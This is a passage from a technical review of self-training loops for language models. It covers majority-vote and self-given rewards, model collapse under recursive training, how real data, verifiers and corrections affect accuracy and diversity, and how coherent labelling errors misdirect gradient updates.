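He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, proved a similar result for majority-vote rewards and then tested what happens as the loop continues. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains models on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can compare the final answer with a known one. The unsupervised version replaces the known answer with a signal from the model. The paper's analysis excludes open-ended self-rewarding of the kind Yuan and colleagues studied.

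With a penalty of weight β on drift, the optimal update for a majority-vote reward multiplies the odds of the winning answer by e^(1/β). This factor was 2 in the earlier example, where each vote doubled the odds of £96. One training step moves the model only part of the way to this optimum, but if every step makes at least some minimum progress, the probability of the majority answer approaches 1 geometrically. The theorem also requires the same answer to win every vote. Under these conditions, the model converges to giving the initial majority answer every time, whether or not it is correct.

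He et al. checked this by training on each of four problems from the MATH dataset separately, with 1,024 samples per vote. At the first step, the majority answer had between 7% and 15% of the samples, and after 50 steps it had more than 98% on all four problems. An answer that starts with a small share of the samples can therefore take over, as long as it starts slightly ahead of every other answer.

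In a more extreme test, they generated eight answers to each of 1,024 problems, scored them once by majority vote and made 1,024 updates from that fixed set. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, while accuracy on three competition benchmarks fell to zero. Shafayat and colleagues had found training stable when they stored the original model's votes as labels, but their model kept writing new answers. In this test the answers were fixed too, so the model could drift far from the version that had written them.

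### Rise and fall by method

For their longer runs, He and colleagues mostly trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction training, on the DAPO problems. With majority voting, accuracy rose and then fell, as in the runs by Shafayat and colleagues. He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the drift penalty and the number of samples, and nearly every setting eventually failed. The most stable combination they found lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. They also compared five self-given rewards.

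| Reward | Which answers score highly | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Those that match the most frequent answer | Slow decline, without collapse in one pass through the data |
| Self-certainty | Those written with next-token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline, without collapse in one pass through the data |
| Probability | Those whose full text is probable | Answers became too short |
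| Trajectory-level entropy | Those whose tokens were probable on average | Answers became repetitive |
| Token-level entropy | Those written with little uncertainty per token on average | Answers became repetitive |

The probability reward fails this way because multiplying probabilities penalises length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token text has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token text has a probability of 0.00003. Fu and colleagues' reward is the logarithm of the same quantity, so it ranks answers identically. Their theory avoids the problem by assuming all answers are equally long. Dividing the logarithm by the length gives the trajectory-level reward, which a model can raise by repeating predictable text.

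These failures are consistent with convergence, because a model that repeats the same phrase is stable and confident, and its κ may be close to 1. But they show that the loop can settle in a very poor state, and that the form of the reward helps determine which state it reaches.

To see whether training corrects errors before the decline, He and colleagues trained a model with the trajectory-level reward on 25 MATH problems, one at a time. On 22 of them, training made the model more confident but did not change whether its greedy-decoded answer was correct. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. For individual problems, then, the effect of training was mostly sharpening.

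### Small datasets

The number of training problems strongly affected whether the loop collapsed. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting on random subsets of DAPO containing between 32 and 16,384 problems. Every run lasted 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Runs on up to 128 problems remained stable, while those on 512 or more collapsed. The results for 32 and 512 problems held across three random seeds.

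Repetition can't explain the difference, because the stable runs on 32 problems used each problem 600 times, while the run on 16,384 used each about once. He et al. suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems through small, local changes, but has to change its general behaviour to become confident on many. The KL divergence from the original model supports this, as it was 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems and about twice that on 512.

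The loop improved the model even when almost all its labels were wrong. He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which the original model gave a wrong majority answer with more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, the wrong labels had reinforced the model's errors on these problems, leaving none of its majority answers right, yet its accuracy on two other sets of competition problems had improved. These runs support the claim that a loop can settle harmlessly, but only for small training sets and a limited number of steps.

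*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for the effect of dataset size. In Ding's account, problems affect one another through shared parameters, and these effects grow with the number of problems until the model gives the same answer to all of them. The number of problems needed for this to begin is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the strength of the connection between them, so doubling the strength cuts the number to about a quarter.

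Ding also trained a small Transformer without gold labels. Removing the shared direction of change prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back. This intervention is stronger evidence than the correlation with dataset size, although a small Transformer may not behave like a large language model. Together, the theory and the experiment suggest that proofs about a single prompt can hold for that prompt but fail to predict what happens when a model trains on thousands.

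### How much the starting model matters

He et al. found large differences between models that started from different points. If the starting model's influence disappeared, these models should end up equally good after enough rounds. The researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B with majority voting. The share of correct rewards stayed above 80% for the version that had already learned from a stronger model's solutions, but fell almost to zero by step 200 for the base model. Both versions of Llama-3.1-8B they tested collapsed, the base version by step 40 and the instruction-trained version later.

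They used this difference to forecast how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning with gold labels. Their measure is the model collapse step, the training step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards a model gives itself are correct. Across seven models from three families, a later collapse strongly predicted a larger gain. It was at least as good a predictor as a common alternative, which measures how much more often a model solves a problem when it has 256 attempts instead of one. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Testing them all took about 1.2 billion generated tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for full training with gold labels.

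The evidence for this tool is still thin. Three of the seven models collapsed within 22 steps and the other four after at least 112, so the correlation may depend largely on the difference between these two groups. He et al. describe the method as needing no gold labels, but finding the collapse step, as they define it, requires knowing which rewards are correct.

The two papers describe different ways the result depends on the initial model. In the idealised loop, the model loses its initial uncertainty, because the probability of its most likely answer to a prompt approaches 1 whether it begins at 0.4 or 0.8. But the model keeps its initial preferences, because the answer that begins as the most likely remains so. Fu and colleagues measure the loss of uncertainty, while He and colleagues' results depend mainly on the model keeping its preferences.

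*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) found another way the starting point can matter. Its language-model experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer 64 multiple-choice questions with a single letter. The reward favoured agreement, and a bonus encouraged the model to keep exploring other answers. In one version, a model that started with a broad spread of answers did not collapse, but at the same settings a model that had already collapsed did not recover. A loop may therefore have more than one stable state, with the starting point deciding which it reaches.

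### Gains beyond sharpening

Sharpening a model's answers to each problem separately can't turn a minority answer into the most common one, yet self-trained models sometimes solve problems that the original model almost never solved. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports such gains for CANON, a method that trains a model using the consensus of its own answers. On a set of competition problems, CANON raised the average share of samples agreeing with the most common answer from 0.68 to 0.81, and the consensus became correct more often. Among problems that the original model had failed in all 32 attempts, the share solved at least once in 32 attempts rose by 33.3 percentage points.

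Failing 32 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, because a model with a 2% chance of success per attempt would fail all 32 attempts about 52% of the time. Some apparent improvement could therefore come from luck in the first test, but the pattern persisted when the researchers grouped the problems using a separate set of samples. On two other benchmarks, the range of problems the model could solve did not grow.

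A model may improve on some problems because of what it learned from another. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a model trained on six problems, one at a time, where the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong. In each case, it learned to solve two unseen problems that it had previously got wrong. But the researchers had chosen favourable test problems, since direct self-training on those two had already led from a wrong answer to a right one. The experiment shows that shared parameters can spread an improvement as well as a mistake, but not how often the improvement is the larger effect.

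## The case that new data and outside checks preserve accuracy and diversity

A loop can lose diversity even if the model never makes a mistake and no reward favours one answer over another. Suppose the prompt is "Name a prime number below 100". There are 25 right answers, and at first the model gives each with probability 0.04, so two samples differ with probability 0.96. In each round the model writes n answers, and the next model learns to give each prime exactly as often as it appeared in those answers.

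On average, a prime's share stays the same from one round to the next. But in any one sample, some primes appear too often and others too rarely by chance, and the successor copies these errors. When n is 100, each prime has a 1.7% chance of missing from the first sample. A missing prime can never return, because every later model gives it a probability of zero.

The average loss follows from picking two of the successor's answers at random. With probability 1/n, both copy the same item in the sample and must agree. Otherwise, they copy two independent answers from the previous model. If H_t is the chance that two answers differ after t rounds, then

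average H_t = H_0 · (1 − 1/n)^t

For n = 100, diversity falls from 0.96 to 0.35, which is 37% of its starting value, after 100 rounds, although every answer is still a prime.

The result changes if the developer keeps the old data. Suppose the pool begins with 100 real answers, each round adds n = 100 samples, and each model trains on the whole pool. In round t, the new batch makes up 1/(t + 1) of the pool, and the average loss of diversity is proportional to the square of that share, or 1/(n(t + 1)²). After 100 rounds, about 99% of the initial diversity remains, and further rounds remove almost none of it.

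Both calculations assume that the samples are independent, that the successor copies their frequencies exactly, that nobody selects among them, and that no new items enter. Biologists know the first calculation as the Wright–Fisher model of genetic drift, the random loss of gene variants in a finite population. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, reproduced the formula in simulation to within 0.5% and then tested trained networks. Networks that generated sequences lost diversity more slowly than the formula predicts, because they gave some probability to items absent from their training data. An image generator lost diversity faster than predicted because it favoured its most common outputs.

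Drift is slow when samples are large. With a million samples per round, diversity, measured as the chance that two answers differ, would take about 690,000 rounds to halve. But rare items can disappear with little effect on this measure. An item that makes up a millionth of the outputs has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a million.

### Model collapse and the first reply

The term model collapse comes from a 2023 preprint that *Nature* published in revised form in 2024 as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained successive models, including language models, on the output of their predecessors. Rare outputs vanished first, and the models then drifted toward their most common behaviour. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists three sources of the accumulating error: chance in finite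 sampling, limits on what a type of model can represent, and imperfections in the training procedure.

Also in 2023, Alemohammad and colleagues compared training loops that used only synthetic data with loops that kept a fixed set of real data or received new real data each round. They found that without enough new real data, either the quality or the diversity of generated images declined.

These experiments mostly replaced old data with new. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that data on the internet accumulate instead. They trained small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model generated a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the previous data or was added to them, and a newly initialised model then trained on the result. Error on held-out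 stories rose with every round when new stories replaced old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated.

The accumulating models also had more training data, which could have explained their advantage. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore ran a third version, in which an entirely synthetic dataset grew at the same rate. Performance still declined, though more slowly, so keeping the original stories mattered. Those stories came from TinyStories, which was written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment shows that a fixed outside source can stabilise the loop even if people didn't write it.

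Their theory explains the difference using linear regression, in which a model learns to predict a number from a weighted sum of d features. Each round produces T examples whose labels contain random noise with variance σ². The expected error after n rounds is

replacing: σ²d/(T − d − 1) · n

accumulating: σ²d/(T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

When data accumulate, round i's data make up a share of 1/i of the pool, so the contribution of that round's noise to the squared error shrinks by a factor of i². The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times the first model's if each round's data replace the last, but only 1.63 times if the data accumulate. If the dataset grows each round but is purely synthetic, the terms shrink as 1/i, and the error is about 5.2 times the first model's and still rising. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in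 Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) notes an earlier result, consistent with the first formula, that fitting a model to one round of synthetic data doubles the variance of its estimates.

Accumulation protected some kinds of models less than others. In image generators trained on celebrity faces, error still rose slowly, and the generated faces kept broad features such as gender but seemed to lose glasses and accessories. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation can avoid collapse under standard statistical assumptions, even as the share of real data approaches zero. But it constructs artificial cases outside those assumptions in which collapse happens arbitrarily quickly.

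Researchers disagree about whether accumulating data prevents collapse partly because they define collapse differently. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that earlier work had identified eight definitions, including a catastrophic rise in error, any rise in error compared with training on real data alone, and the disappearance of rare data. An error that stops rising at 1.64 times its starting value counts as collapse under the second definition but not the first.

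*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that a penalty generally persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero, and that the penalty is greater for larger models when the synthetic data differ significantly from the real data. *Position* (2025) counters that such results should not be read as proof that breakdown is inevitable. A well-known theorem guarantees stability when the share of real data is large enough, but stability is possible without meeting this condition.

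### How little new data is enough?

A pool that receives no new real data can stay stable, but it can't correct the errors in its first sample. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, worked out how much new real data a model needs to approach the true distribution. Their model estimates the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution. In each round it receives a batch with a share α drawn from its current estimate and the rest from the real distribution. It then re-estimates from everything collected so far, without labels showing which data are real.

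They proved that the estimates converge to the truth if and only if the following sum grows without limit:

Σ (real share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of the pool)

With batches of constant size, the second factor shrinks roughly as 1/t. Any fixed share of real data above zero therefore suffices, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The share can even shrink toward zero if it does so slowly enough. A share of about 1/ln(t) suffices, but 1/√t shrinks too fast. Without any new real data, the average squared error of the mean stays between one and two times its initial value.

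These results concern infinitely many rounds, and the practical results are less encouraging. If real data make up more than half of each batch, error falls at the same rate as with real data alone, but otherwise it falls more slowly. When 90% of the new data is synthetic, halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data, and when 99% is synthetic it takes about 10^15 times as much. Error can also rise before it falls. In a simulation that began with 20 real samples and added ten samples per round, the squared error first rose by 25% with 90% synthetic data and by 62% with 99%.

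The same theory predicts that in a pool of a million samples, 90% to 95% of them synthetic, a perfect detector of synthetic data would reduce the squared error about a thousandfold. Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator on a mix of real and synthetic data. Every version that received some new real images improved on its starting quality, but those with a large synthetic share eventually stopped improving, which the theory does not predict.

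Keeping every old sample isn't always practical. Gilestro analysed a loop that discards its old data but adds m real samples to n synthetic ones in each round, and showed that diversity settles at a fixed level instead of falling to zero. When m is much smaller than n, that level is approximately

2m/(2m + 1) × the diversity of the real data

Adding one real item per round preserves two-thirds of the diversity, and adding ten preserves 95%, whether the synthetic sample contains hundreds of items or millions. If one new real answer joined the 100 synthetic ones in each round of the prime example, the chance that two answers differ would settle at about 0.64, or at 0.91 with ten new real answers.

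Gilestro concludes that in a training loop that discards earlier data, the variety that survives depends on the number of real samples, not their share of the data. Turgeman and Tirer studied how fast a model approaches the truth in a loop that keeps all earlier data, and found that the speed depends on the share of real samples.

Preserving a particular rare item takes far more data. The chance that an item with frequency p appears among m real samples is about 1 − e^(−mp). If an item makes up one in 10,000 of the real data, 10,000 real samples per round give only a 63% chance of including it. Targeting the samples helps. In one simulation with 1,000 items in ten topics, real data aimed at a single topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, while the same amount spread across all ten preserved 7%. Gilestro also found that new data could not restore lost items once the loop was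 using its own collapsed output as the reference, so real data must arrive before the items are lost.

Simple counts can miss this kind of loss. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image generators on small mixtures of real and synthetic pictures of clothing, adding random disturbances to some of the synthetic ones. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The classifier was labelling some disturbed images of other items as bags, and bags that had been typical had become less so.

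New data from other models may not help either. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, studied networks in which each model trains on its own real data and on other models' outputs. They proved that a network near equilibrium returns to it after a small disturbance if the weight on synthetic data is low enough. The safe weight falls as models respond more strongly to one another. But the exchange makes the models more alike, so a stable network can still lose the differences that made its models useful to one another.

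### Reused random numbers

In the prime example, each answer is an independent draw. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, found that ordinary software can break this independence and make diversity collapse within three rounds. They used vLLM, a program for running language models. To choose a token, vLLM draws a random positive number x for every token in the vocabulary, divides the token's probability p by its x, and picks the token with the largest result. Across independent requests, vLLM picks each token with probability p.

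These random numbers depend on a seed, the starting value of the random-number generator. If the user sets one seed for a whole batch, every request receives the same numbers in the same order. The share of requests in which a token wins, averaged over the numbers drawn for its competitors, is then

e^(−x(1 − p)/p)

If a token with a probability of 0.05 is randomly assigned x = 0.01, the sampler selects it in about 83% of requests instead of 5%. Training on these outputs raises the token's probability. If the next round reuses the seed, the token gets the same x, and the sampler selects it even more often.

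Liu and Han tested this with language models of one to four billion parameters. In each round, a model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, a filter kept 2,100 of the resulting texts, and they trained a fresh copy of the original model on those. They measured diversity as the fraction of four-word sequences that were unique. The table gives this fraction after three rounds for two models, both of which started at 0.98 or above.

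| Seed shared across the batch? | Seed reused every round? | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| Yes | No | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| No | Yes | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| No | No | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The rapid loss occurred only when the seed was both shared and reused. Seven models from five families fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 with a shared, reused seed but stayed at 0.98 or higher with independent seeds. In four of the collapsed runs, a single phrase ended up in at least 99% of the texts. Ordinary drift could not have caused this, since the formula for H predicts a loss of about 0.14% over three rounds with 2,100 independent samples.

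Changing the seed after the collapse did not fully undo the damage. When Liu and Han gave each request its own seed, the collapsed StableLM-2-1.6B recovered most of its diversity, reaching 0.82, but the dominant phrase still appeared in 46% of its texts. A separate seed for every request removes the cause. Changing the shared seed each round helped only partly, and in longer runs one phrase still reached 15% of one model's texts and another reached 30% of a second model's.

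Self-training was still harmful with independent seeds. Five of eight models drifted slowly, and a separate language model assigned their texts lower and lower probability. The other three became incoherent within three rounds, but still scored as diverse because almost all their four-word sequences were unique.

It is unclear how many earlier reports of collapse involved reused seeds. Liu and Han found the pattern in one peer-reviewed study. In its released data for one round, three-quarters of the texts each appeared 54 to 60 times, close to the 64 copies its sampling script would produce. They do not claim that this explains the study's conclusions. Most of their own comparisons used a single run per setting, and the effect disappeared when they sampled at a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely.

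### Verifiers that select

New data can restore missing answers, but a training loop also needs a way to remove wrong ones. In the jacket problem, a program can take 20% off each proposed price and compare the result with £80. It accepts £100 and rejects £96 and £64, however common they are. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that this kind of selection can prevent collapse and let developers keep scaling up with synthetic data.

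An imperfect verifier can be enough. Suppose that it accepts right answers with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. Among the accepted answers,

right : wrong = (right : wrong before checking) × φ/ψ

The check raises the share of right answers in the data whenever it accepts right answers at a higher rate (φ) than wrong ones (ψ). Right answers become the majority when φ/ψ exceeds the ratio of wrong to right answers in the model's output. If a model is right 30% of the time, φ/ψ must be above 2.33. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a ratio of 3, so 56% of the accepted answers are right. If the next model reproduces that share and its answers pass through the same check, the share rises to 79%, and another round raises it to 92%.

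This improvement depends on φ/ψ staying the same, which is unlikely if the verifier consistently misses certain mistakes. Suppose the jacket model gives £96 with probability 0.45, £100 (the correct answer) with 0.40 and £64 with 0.15, and a weaker check only requires the answer to be more than £80. It rejects every £64 and accepts every £96. After the first round, the share of correct answers rises from 40% to 47%, but the share of £96 also rises, from 45% to 53%. Later rounds bring no further improvement because the check accepts both remaining answers. A verifier's average accuracy on the first model's outputs can therefore overstate its value in later rounds.

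A perfect verifier does not preserve diversity either. In the prime example, it accepts every answer, so drift continues as before. If the model also gave some wrong answers, filtering could speed up the loss. A successor that learns from 50 accepted answers instead of 100 loses 2% of its diversity per round instead of 1%, unless the developer generates more answers to replace the rejected ones.

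### Corrections before training

A correction function repairs an output instead of discarding it, so it can help even when all of a model's answers to a prompt are wrong.

*Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) proves that a loop with ideal correction is exponentially more stable than one without. In the equation for error over rounds, suppose *a* is 1.1, meaning that each mistake leads to 1.1 mistakes in the next round, and correction removes a fifth of them, lowering *a* to 0.88. After ten rounds, an initial error grows to 2.6 times its size without correction but shrinks to 0.28 times its size with it. The ratio between the two errors grows by a factor of 1.25 every round. The theorem also shows that correction reduces unwanted variation between training runs.

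Correction functions are imperfect in practice, so the paper also tested an imperfect one on a model that generates human movements. A simulated body, subject to the laws of physics, tried to imitate each movement, and its attempt became the training example. Training with this correction produced better movements than training without it, and it avoided collapse even with as much synthetic data as real data. The check worked because physical laws supply information about movement that doesn't come from the model, but few comparable rules exist for essays or cover letters.

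Correction can also reduce variety if it replaces many different mistakes with the same answer. If the task is to name a prime number, a function that replaces every non-prime answer with 53 would make all the answers correct but would also make 53 far too common.

### Right more often, on fewer problems

Even when every training example is correct, a model can become more reliable on familiar problems while losing the ability to solve others. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

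Suppose a model solves one problem with probability 0.60 and another with probability 0.05. Its average pass@1 is 0.33, but its average pass@64 is 0.98 because it nearly always solves both within 64 attempts. If training changes the probabilities to 0.95 and 0.001, pass@1 rises to 0.48 while pass@64 falls to 0.53.

Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, observed this trade-off in a loop with an exact verifier. Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, received two examples of a text transformation, such as reformatting a date, and wrote a short program to reproduce it. An interpreter ran each program on further examples, and only programs that passed became training data. The loop used no larger model or human-written solutions.

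With eight attempts per task, the share of tasks the model solved rose in both rounds that Strozzi reports for one run, by 6.4 and then 2.3 percentage points on an easier set and by 3.2 and then 3.9 points on a harder one. But with 64 attempts, the original model solved more tasks than the trained one in all four runs. Strozzi concludes that self-training concentrated probability on programs the model could already write. Lucky passes are unlikely to explain the original model's lead, because a random program matched the visible examples only 0.5% of the time. Four runs of one small model on one kind of task are limited evidence.

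Reinforcement learning with gold labels can also narrow a model's outputs. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) compared several training methods on mathematics and science problems. On OlympiadBench, the original model solved 28.5% of the problems in one attempt and 78.5% in 256. All the methods raised the one-attempt score, but several, including GRPO, fell below the original model when given many attempts. One method, BBG, matched or exceeded the original model's 256-attempt score on both OlympiadBench and MinervaMath, so the narrowing is not inevitable.

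A developer can also accept lower single-attempt accuracy in return for broader coverage. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* compared majority-vote training runs with and without a reward for exploring less common answers. Across six pairs of runs, the reward lowered pass@1 but raised pass@8 and pass@32. It also cut the share of problems with nearly unanimous answers by about 72 percentage points, but did not reliably change the accuracy of the majority answer.

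Ye and colleagues found that a loop can retain more coverage without gold labels when it uses OM-GRPO, which excludes the final answer's tokens from the updates. Its pass@k was competitive with training on gold labels and better than the other label-free methods. The number of different answers stayed close to that of the gold-label runs, whereas it fell under majority voting. The researchers attribute this partly to the method's softer reward.

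There is also evidence that training can extend the set of problems a model can solve. Strozzi cites ProRL, a method that runs reinforcement learning for thousands of steps on varied tasks and periodically resets the reference model. Its developers reported higher pass@k at every number of attempts, and solutions to problems the original model had never solved. Strozzi suggests that ProRL's longer training and greater exploration may explain the difference. He also questions how new such solutions are, because in his own experiments the original model could solve seemingly impossible types of task when given more samples.

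## Whether errors cancel or add up

The effect of wrong labels on a model may depend on whether the errors push its parameters in the same direction. The share of labels that are wrong does not reliably predict the effect. In experiments by He and colleagues, a model trained on 32 problems whose voted labels were almost all wrong still improved on other problems, while runs on larger sets collapsed.

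A training step adds up the changes from many prompts and applies the total to one set of parameters, so errors on different prompts can cancel. Theories that treat each prompt separately, such as the convergence proofs for majority voting by He and colleagues and in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), do not account for this. In these theories, each wrong label makes the model worse on its own prompt, so more wrong labels mean more harm.

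### Adding arrows

Each prompt's contribution to an update is like an arrow whose direction shows which parameters change and whose length shows by how much. The sum of 100 arrows of length 1 has length 100 if they all point the same way, but only about 10, the square root of 100, if they point in random directions, because most of the movement cancels. For 10,000 arrows, the lengths are 10,000 and about 100.

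Most real cases lie between these extremes. For B arrows of typical length s,

length of the sum = s · √( B · (1 + (B − 1)ρ) )

where ρ is roughly the average cosine of the angle between two arrows. A cosine is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. If ρ is 0.02, two arrows are on average about 89° apart and look almost unrelated. Yet 100 of them sum to a length of 17, and 10,000 sum to about 1,400, or 14 times the random figure. Adding more arrows makes a faint common tendency dominate.

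Errors are incoherent if ρ is near zero and coherent if they share a direction. A vote for £96 in the jacket problem and a wrong vote in a geometry problem probably push the parameters in unrelated directions. A judge that scores short answers higher pushes them in the same direction on every prompt.

### Comparing two updates on the same answers

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) measured how coherent the errors of majority voting are. They stored a compressed copy of each sampled answer's gradient, which is the change in parameters that would make the answer more probable. A GRPO update is a sum of these gradients with weights determined by the rewards, so the researchers could calculate the update that any reward would produce from the same answers. They did this for five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, mainly on prompts where some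 answers were correct and others incorrect according to the gold labels.

A prompt's own label had little effect on how the model's answers to that prompt changed. On the three models where the researchers measured this, a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt at a batch size of 64. The first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base included 76 prompts with a wrong majority answer. The researchers estimated that the majority-vote update would still make correct answers more likely on 82% of them, because the other prompts' gradients outweighed the gradient from the wrong label.

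To compare the updates, they split the majority-vote update into two parts:

majority-vote update = (1 − β) · gold update + sideways part

The shrinkage, β, is the share of the gold update that is missing under voting. The sideways part is at right angles to the gold update, and the misdirection, R, is its length divided by the length of the gold update. Moderate shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, but misdirection changes what the model learns. For Qwen3-4B-Base before training, β was −0.055 and R was 0.43. The update from voting therefore went slightly further than the gold update in the gold direction, but was turned about 22° away from it.

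Their Proposition 2 gives the size of the misdirection:

R² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

Here B is the number of prompts in the batch and ε is the share with a wrong majority label. The sideways errors have typical length s_e and alignment ρ_e, and the gold contributions have typical length s_g and alignment ρ_g. If ρ_e is zero, the numerator in brackets stays at 1 while the denominator grows with B, so misdirection shrinks toward zero however many labels are wrong. If the errors share a direction, the numerator and denominator both grow, and R approaches a floor of ε · (s_e/s_g) · √(ρ_e/ρ_g).

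The next table applies the formula to an invented case in which 30% of the labels are wrong, the errors are the same length as the gold contributions, and ρ_g is 0.02.

| Prompts in the batch | R when ρ_e = 0 | R when ρ_e = 0.02 | R when ρ_e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

With 16 prompts, slightly coherent errors are hard to distinguish from incoherent ones, but with 4,096 prompts they cause five times as much misdirection.

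In the simple case where each gold reward flips independently with probability ε, the average update is (1 − 2ε) times the gold update. With 30% of the rewards wrong, it is 40% as long but points in the same direction.

### Correcting for sampling noise

Comparing two updates directly understates how well they agree, because each depends on a limited selection of prompts. Even two gold updates from separate halves of the prompts had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84, depending on the model. Wilson and colleagues therefore measured three cosines between halves: X for voting against gold, Y for gold against gold, and Z for voting against voting. They then calculated

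c∞ = X / √(YZ)

which estimates the cosine between the two average updates over an unlimited number of prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, X was 0.399, Y was 0.438 and Z was 0.362, so c∞ is about 1.00. The low value of X thus reflected sampling noise and not a difference between the rewards. On all five models c∞ was between 0.99 and 1.02. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

Voting errors were about as incoherent as the updates from a random reward. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the average alignment of voting errors was at most 0.0004. The average for gold contributions was 0.022 on prompts where the majority was correct and 0.007 on prompts where it was wrong.

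The main comparison leaves out prompts on which gold labels give no update, such as those where every answer is wrong. A majority vote can still train the model on these prompts. Including them for Qwen3-4B-Base kept c∞ close to 1 (0.985) but raised misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75.

Formatting may also explain part of the agreement. Both rewards give 0 to a response if the grading program can't extract an answer from it, which was the case for a third of Qwen3-4B-Base's responses at the first training step. Both rewards therefore train the model to present its answers in the required form, which could give the two updates a common direction unrelated to mathematics. This is an inference, but it would fit a result the researchers could not explain. Gold updates agreed with each other much less at step 10, when the share of responses with an extractable answer was close to its peak, than at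 the start or at step 20.

### Random mistakes and mistakes that follow a rule

Using the same answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Wilson and colleagues flipped the same share of gold rewards in two ways, changing only which rewards were wrong. In one version, they chose the rewards at random. In the other, they rejected the longest correct answers and accepted the shortest incorrect ones.

| Reward | Wrong rewards | Alignment of errors (ρ_e) | Agreement with gold (c∞) |
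|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 9.8% | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| Random flips | 20.4% | 0.001 | 1.01 |
| Random flips | 30.8% | under 0.001 | 1.04 |
| Flips by length | 9.7% | 0.048 | 0.77 |
| Flips by length | 20.4% | 0.043 | 0.29 |
| Flips by length | 31.4% | 0.042 | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | under 0.001 | 1.00 |
| Self-certainty vote | 23.3% | 0.002 | 0.975 |
| Separate reward model | not applicable | 0.054 | 0.98 |

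When about 20% of the rewards were wrong, random flips left the average update aligned with gold, but flips based on length rotated it by about 73°. At 31%, the length-based flips made the average update point slightly away from gold. Under the researchers' formula, a negative cosine means β is above 1, so the errors had reversed the gold component of the update.

The paper concludes that the structure of errors matters and their rate does not, but the results for the length rule support only the first claim. Under that rule, agreement fell from 0.77 to −0.13 as the share of wrong rewards tripled, although ρ_e hardly changed. The error rate therefore matters a great deal when errors share a direction.

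The damage depends on the size of the errors and how directly they oppose the gold update, as well as on their alignment. The reward model's errors were more aligned than the length rule's, but its updates stayed much closer to gold.

Majority voting gave few wrong rewards in this comparison, but it also did well where it was wrong more often. In the first Qwen3-4B-Base batch, the majority was wrong on 76 of the 164 prompts in the main comparison, but c∞ was still 1.00. The self-certainty vote, which picks the answer with the highest combined confidence, did slightly but measurably worse.

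The reward model's cosine similarity of 0.98 corresponds to a turn of about 11°, which seems harmless in one update. But if the same preference persists across updates, the sideways movement would grow in proportion to the progress, at about a fifth of its size. This inference rests on a single measurement, but it suggests how a judge's mild bias toward length could become visible over several rounds.

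### Experiments with faulty checkers

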